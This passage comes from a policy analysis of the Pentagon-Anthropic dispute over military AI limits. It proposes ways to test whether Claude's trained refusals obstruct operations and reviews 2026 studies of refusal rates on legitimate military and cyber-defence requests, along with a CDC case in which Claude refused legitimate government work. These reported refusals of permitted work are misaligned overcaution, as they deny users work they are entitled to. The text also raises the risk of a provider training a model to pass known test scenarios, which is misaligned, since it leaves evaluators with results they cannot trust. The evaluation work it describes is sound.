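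Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported that the draft would also bar the military from using AI to monitor or profile people in the United States. The Arms Control Association found the draft's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in the rival Democratic bills. Schiff's bill, for example, would stop the Department from buying Americans' personal data from brokers, the practice that worried Amodei.

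If Congress passed limits like these, they would bind the Department even under a contract for all lawful uses, whichever company supplied the model. They would also address Michael's complaint that an unelected company was making policy. But the bills mostly deal with weapons testing, and none of the five would set up a reviewer to decide whether a restriction has really obstructed an operation.

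Nothing had passed by late October. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's bill in July in protest at the war with Iran. The Senate bill was still stalled when the House approved its own version by 216 votes to 212, a count reported in the Washington Examiner's *House passes $1.14 trillion defense policy bill amid Iran war*. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) still urged Congress to include limits on military AI.

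### Leaks, delay and outside control

Every additional person who learns about a military plan could leak it, but a reviewer would rarely need the plan. To find out whether a contract clause blocks missile defence, a reviewer has to read the clause, the system's design and the test results, none of which gives the date or target of an operation. The test results are the most dangerous to share because they could show an enemy which decoys fool the software. Slotkin and Barrett both dealt with this by requiring an unclassified notice and allowing a secret annex. Outsiders with security clearances, including the National Research Council's committee on encryption, have handled comparable material.

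Review can come too late, as the Senate's study of the CIA did, but a demand to rewrite a contract is seldom an emergency. The Department and Anthropic argued for about five months before the ultimatum, and GAO audited the test office in about six months. If the Department had asked for a review when the talks began, it might have had at least preliminary findings before Hegseth set his deadline.

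The Department's deepest objection was to outsiders having any say in operations. In February Parnell wrote that no company would "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". A review by GAO or an inspector general would not give a company that power. The secretary would still make the decision and could demand the change whatever the findings. Unfavourable findings would make the demand harder to defend in public, however, and some officials would no doubt consider that interference.

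Officers might also hesitate in a real attack if they expected investigators to second-guess them. Kelly's bill is meant to reduce that fear by modelling its repository of incidents on aviation safety reporting, in which pilots can describe their own mistakes with some protection from punishment. The bill would also let operators report doubts about a weapon without fear of reprisal. Officers could be invited to report in the same way when they thought a provider's limit had endangered a mission. Reviewers would then have a record of obstructed operations, which nobody outside the Department has now.

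## Testing a scenario against the model

A reviewer with access to the model could test much of a use-case claim by experiment. Michael said that AI could save a base full of sleeping soldiers from a drone swarm, and that Anthropic's limits would prevent this. To test his claim, someone has to specify what information the AI would receive, what it would have to do and how quickly.

### From a story to a test plan

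A plan for the drone swarm might specify the following:

1. The model receives radar tracks of 300 objects, including decoys, birds and a few friendly aircraft, and a list of the base's working lasers, guns and jammers.
2. It must assign a weapon to each hostile drone.
3. It has ten seconds to produce the first assignments.
4. It succeeds if at least 95% of the drones have a weapon assigned in time and no friendly aircraft does.

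The Department and the provider should agree on the plan before testing begins. Otherwise, a side that disliked the result could change the time limit or discard runs it considered unrealistic.

Evaluators would then give the same cases to three systems: the model as delivered, a version without the trained refusals in question, and the best existing tool, here the software that already matches targets to weapons. For each run they would record any refusal, any errors and the time until a usable answer arrived. They should count evasive replies, blank replies and outright refusals separately because these may have different causes, even though none of them helps a commander. If an operator could rephrase a refused request, the test should allow that and record the extra time it takes.

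| Model as delivered | Model without the refusals | Existing tool | What the result would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Succeeds | Fails | The refusals block necessary work |
| Refuses | Succeeds | Succeeds | The refusals block the model, but the base can manage without it |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | The model is needed, and its training does not get in the way |
| Fails | Fails | Either | Removing the refusals would not help |

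Only the result in the top row supports the use-case claim. Even then, the provider might be able to retrain the model for this one task and keep its other limits.

The version without refusals would be the hardest to obtain, because Anthropic would have to train it, and the retraining could change other abilities. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) modified a military model to refuse less, and it became slightly worse at other military tasks.

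An easier check is to give the same model a similar problem on a different subject. Matching lasers to drones is mathematically similar to matching ambulances to emergency calls. If Claude solved the ambulance problem but declined the drone problem, its training would be the obstacle. If it got both wrong, it would lack the ability, and changing its limits would not save the base.

Evaluators could use a similar design to test claims about poor advice. Michael told CNBC that Claude had a "different policy preference" built in, which could leave soldiers with "ineffective weapons, ineffective body armor", according to The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*. Claude could give poor advice without refusing any request. Evaluators could give Claude and its competitors the same armour problems and ask engineers to grade the answers without knowing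 which model wrote each one. Michael does not appear to have cited any such comparison.

### How many runs a test needs

A model can answer the same request differently each time, so a single run proves little. If Claude refused 1% of requests, its chance of answering *n* in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls just below 5% at 299 runs. Evaluators who see no refusals in about 300 runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the refusal rate is below 1%. If they see one refusal, they need 473 runs in total to say the same.

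| Refusal rate to rule out | Runs needed, with no refusals |
|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |

Whether a 1% refusal rate is low enough depends on the job. If each request had an independent 1% chance of being refused, a system that sent Claude 100 requests during an attack would have a 63% chance of at least one refusal.

Comparing two systems requires a different calculation. Suppose the existing tool fails in 20% of runs, and planners expect a model to reduce that to 5%. The number of runs each system needs is roughly

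*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 − 0.05)² ≈ 73

The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the risk of seeing a difference that does not exist. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, which is called 80% power. In 73 runs, the evaluators would expect about 15 failures from the existing tool and 4 from the model. More cautious versions of the formula require up to 88 runs. Detecting a small improvement, such as a fall from 6% to 5%, would take more than 8,000 runs per system.

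These numbers assume that the runs are independent. Ten runs each of 30 scenarios provide less evidence than one run each of 300. If Claude always responded to a given wording in the same way, the evaluators would have only 30 independent results, and 30 results with no refusals rule out only refusal rates above about 10%.

### Why a contract term needs a legal reading

This experiment can detect a trained refusal but not the effect of a contract term, because deleting the usage policy would not change the model's answers. Finding out whether the policy forbids a use requires reading it.

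The reading can still be systematic. An independent lawyer could write 40 borderline cases, such as a laser that fires by itself at a drone flying close to a crewed helicopter. Lawyers for the Department and Anthropic would separately mark each case as permitted or forbidden. If they agreed on 38, the "grey area" that officials complained about would be small, and the parties could settle the other two in the contract. If they disagreed on 20, the Department's complaint would be justified.

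Neither method would detect projects that officers abandoned because of the policy. A reviewer would have to look for those in planning documents and interviews.

### Measured refusals of legitimate requests

Researchers published at least three relevant measurements in 2026, and their results differ enormously.

FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that sells military models. For their main test, US Army veterans wrote 221 realistic, common queries that a model was likely to refuse. Of the 31 public models tested, DeepSeek R1 had the lowest rate of outright refusal, at 25.8%, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest, at 98.2%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet refused 33.5% of the queries and Claude 4.5 Opus refused 45.1%.

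Claude Sonnet answered only 46.6% of the queries. Its rate of outright refusal understates the problem, because it also deflected some queries and returned blank replies to 12.8%. The researchers attributed the blank replies to separate guardrail software, which would probably be easy to remove for a military customer.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) used 2,390 real prompts from a competition in which students defend live computer networks against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting evasive and watered-down answers as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest rate, at 19.5%.

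*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. Most of the models refused none. The calculation above gives 95% confidence that a model with no refusals would refuse fewer than 0.6% of similar questions.

| Study | Requests | Refusal rates |
|---|---|---|
| Johns and colleagues | Exam questions that the researchers had checked to avoid violent content | 0% to 1.7% |
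| Campbell and colleagues | Real prompts from a cyber defence competition | 6.6% to 19.5% |
| FitzGerald and colleagues | Veterans' queries, chosen because models were likely to refuse them | 25.8% to 98.2% |

The choice of requests probably explains most of the difference. A company could cite the top row to show that its model doesn't hinder military work, and an official could cite the bottom row to show that it does. A claim about a specific use case should rest on the rate for the requests in that scenario. None of the studies measured that rate or tested Claude Gov.

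The EdgeRunner results weaken the idea that a contract allowing all lawful uses prevents refusals. OpenAI accepted such a contract in February 2026, yet the public version of its GPT 5.2 refused 95.2% of the veterans' queries, far more than either Claude model. xAI's Grok 4 refused 45.1%, the same as Claude 4.5 Opus. The versions these companies supply for classified networks may behave very differently, but the difference would come from their training. Even a model that EdgeRunner had adapted from one of OpenAI's for military work refused 96.7%.

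Campbell and colleagues also found that a legitimate user may not be able to talk a model out of refusing. Models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned the user's authority, for example by saying "I'm on the blue team" (the defenders), compared with 11.6% of other prompts. Harder tasks could account for part of that gap, but the rate fell to 13.7% when the researchers removed the statements of authority from the same prompts. They suspected that models had learned to associate such statements with attempts to trick them.

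The models refused 43.8% of requests for help making a system harder to attack and none of those about reading logs. An average over all tasks can therefore hide a high refusal rate on the most urgent ones. A program that calls the model automatically might stop after a refusal, whereas a student could rephrase the prompt.

### What happened at the CDC

The best-documented case of Claude refusing legitimate government work occurred in 2025, when the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The case confirms that such refusals happen outside researchers' tests, but not how often. The account by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California omits how many prompts the agency sent, what they contained, and how long the staff waited for an answer.

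The cause is also unclear. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic prevents Claude from helping to make biological weapons. One guess is that Claude mistook a public health agency's routine questions about dangerous germs for requests for such help. The commercial version's monitoring software could also have blocked the prompts.

The court saw no sign that the CDC was dissatisfied with Anthropic's remedy, but the remedy may have taken a while. The recorded exchange in the contract talks began on 4 December 2025, and in one of the emails Anthropic described the problem as "now almost resolved". A base under attack cannot wait for a supplier to adjust a model, as a public health agency often can.

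The episode is therefore a good reason to test a model on a customer's own requests before the customer relies on it. The two limits that Anthropic defended had nothing to do with the episode, so it is a poor argument for removing them.

### Testing Anthropic's claim about reliability

Anthropic's main argument for its limit on weapons is also a claim about what a model can do, so it should have to pass the same kind of test. Amodei wrote that leading AI systems were "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and could not match "the critical judgment that our highly trained, professional troops exhibit every day" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*).

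According to the district court, Anthropic based this view on Claude's training and testing. But Amodei named no task and gave no error rate in his public statement. Anyone who asks the Department for evidence about its missile scenario should also ask Anthropic for its test results, or at least ask it to show them to a cleared reviewer.

Amodei's comparison with troops suggests how to make the claim precise. The D.C. Circuit described an autonomous use of Claude as one in which Claude identifies a military target, determines that the conditions for attacking are met, and launches the strike. Evaluators could give Claude and trained crews the same simulated radar tracks and compare their error rates at each stage. Amodei would be right about base defence if Claude attacked friendly aircraft, or missed hostile ones, significantly more often than the crews did.

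Some of the evidence from Johns and colleagues supports him. The two best models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, got 95.4% of the questions right, so they broke a military rule about once every 22 questions, even with only three answers to choose from. The weakest model scored 81.1%. Models were less reliable when they had to weigh competing values, such as how much harm to civilians a military advantage can justify. The researchers concluded that it would be premature to use general-purpose models to support military decisions without additional controls.

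Other results in the same study count against Amodei. The best models did well on questions about identifying targets and recognising hostile intent, tasks similar to those a defensive weapon has to perform. The only recent Claude model tested was Haiku 4.5, a small model, and the strongest models available by late 2026 would probably score higher. No soldiers took the test, so nobody knows whether the trained professionals he refers to would score above or below 95%.

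An exam is also very different from a battle. Johns and colleagues wrote that theirs did not test how a model handles uncertain sensor readings or enemy deception, and that a high score should not count as "readiness for autonomous use". Neither Anthropic nor the Department appears to have published a more direct measurement.

Such a measurement would have to be demanding. If 50 friendly aircraft passed a base every day and an automated laser wrongly fired at 0.1% of them, it would attack a friendly aircraft about every 20 days. With one error in 10,000, it would still attack one about every 200 days. To show that the error rate was below one in 10,000, evaluators would need about 30,000 simulated flights without a mistake.

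Amodei's claim was plausible when he made it, because nobody had shown that a language model could meet a standard like this. But it is about particular models and tasks, so it needs retesting whenever either changes.

### What usage logs could show

Logs record how a model actually behaved, which laboratory tests can only predict. A useful log would contain each prompt and reply, the time, the model version and whether the user had to try again. The Department or the contractors that host the model would hold any such logs, and presumably also the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitoring software records.

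Suppose a reviewer found 400 refusals among 200,000 requests from the first month of a war, a rate of 0.2%. The reviewer would also want to know what the refused requests were for. If most came from staff who were drafting memos and got an answer a minute later by rephrasing, the refusals would have done little harm. If 30 came from crews under fire, the Department would have strong evidence for retraining the model. The Department could have searched any logs from the Venezuela raid or the war with Iran in this way.

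The district court accepted that Anthropic had "only ever received positive feedback" about Claude's performance from government customers, apart from the dispute over usage restrictions. This suggests that refusals by Claude Gov were not a serious problem. However, the evidence came from Anthropic, and an officer annoyed by a refusal might have complained to Palantir instead, or not complained at all.

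An officer who knows that the contract forbids a use will probably never type the request, so even a complete log could contain no refusals when the usage policy had stopped an important project. Logs would be better evidence about Anthropic's other worry, that officials might use Claude for mass surveillance, because they would include those requests.

The Department holds the logs and has an interest in what they show, so it could release ten alarming refusals and withhold the thousands of requests that went smoothly. To prevent this, the hosting company could keep a copy that nobody can edit, and an inspector general could draw a random sample from it. Anthropic would need at least a summary of the failures, without the secret details, to correct them in the next model.

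A software audit like the one Michael mentioned to the court might find tampering, but it would not measure how often Claude declines an honest request.

### The limits of testing

The quality of a test depends on its scenarios, and the people who write them usually have a view about the result. The EdgeRunner researchers looked for requests that models would refuse, while Johns and colleagues removed content that might trigger refusals. A fairer test would sample requests from logs of ordinary work and add a separate set of rare emergencies. Evaluators should report results for each set separately, because a model could handle thousands of routine requests perfectly and still fail in the emergency that Michael described.

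Secrecy limits what outsiders can check. A realistic test of missile defence would need secret data about radars and decoys, so the public could see at most the score. Even EdgeRunner keeps its main test private for national security reasons, although American service members and civil servants can ask to audit it. Independent researchers therefore cannot confirm that all 221 queries were legitimate.

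Results also go out of date, because a new version of Claude might refuse a request even if the previous version never did in 300 runs. The Department could catch many unwanted changes within days by adding a standard set of scenarios to the tests it already runs on each version, though Hegseth's 30-day target for putting new models into service would leave little time to fix them. The Department would have to keep some of the scenarios secret from Anthropic, because a provider that saw them could train its model to pass them.

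Michael's hardest point to answer was that nobody can foresee every use, and an unforeseen use can't be tested. The Department could narrow this gap by adding a random sample of recent requests to its tests every month, so that new uses would be tested soon after officers thought of them. The model would still be untested in the first emergency of a new kind. A contract for all lawful uses would let a commander use Claude in that emergency, but it would not make Claude more likely to be right.
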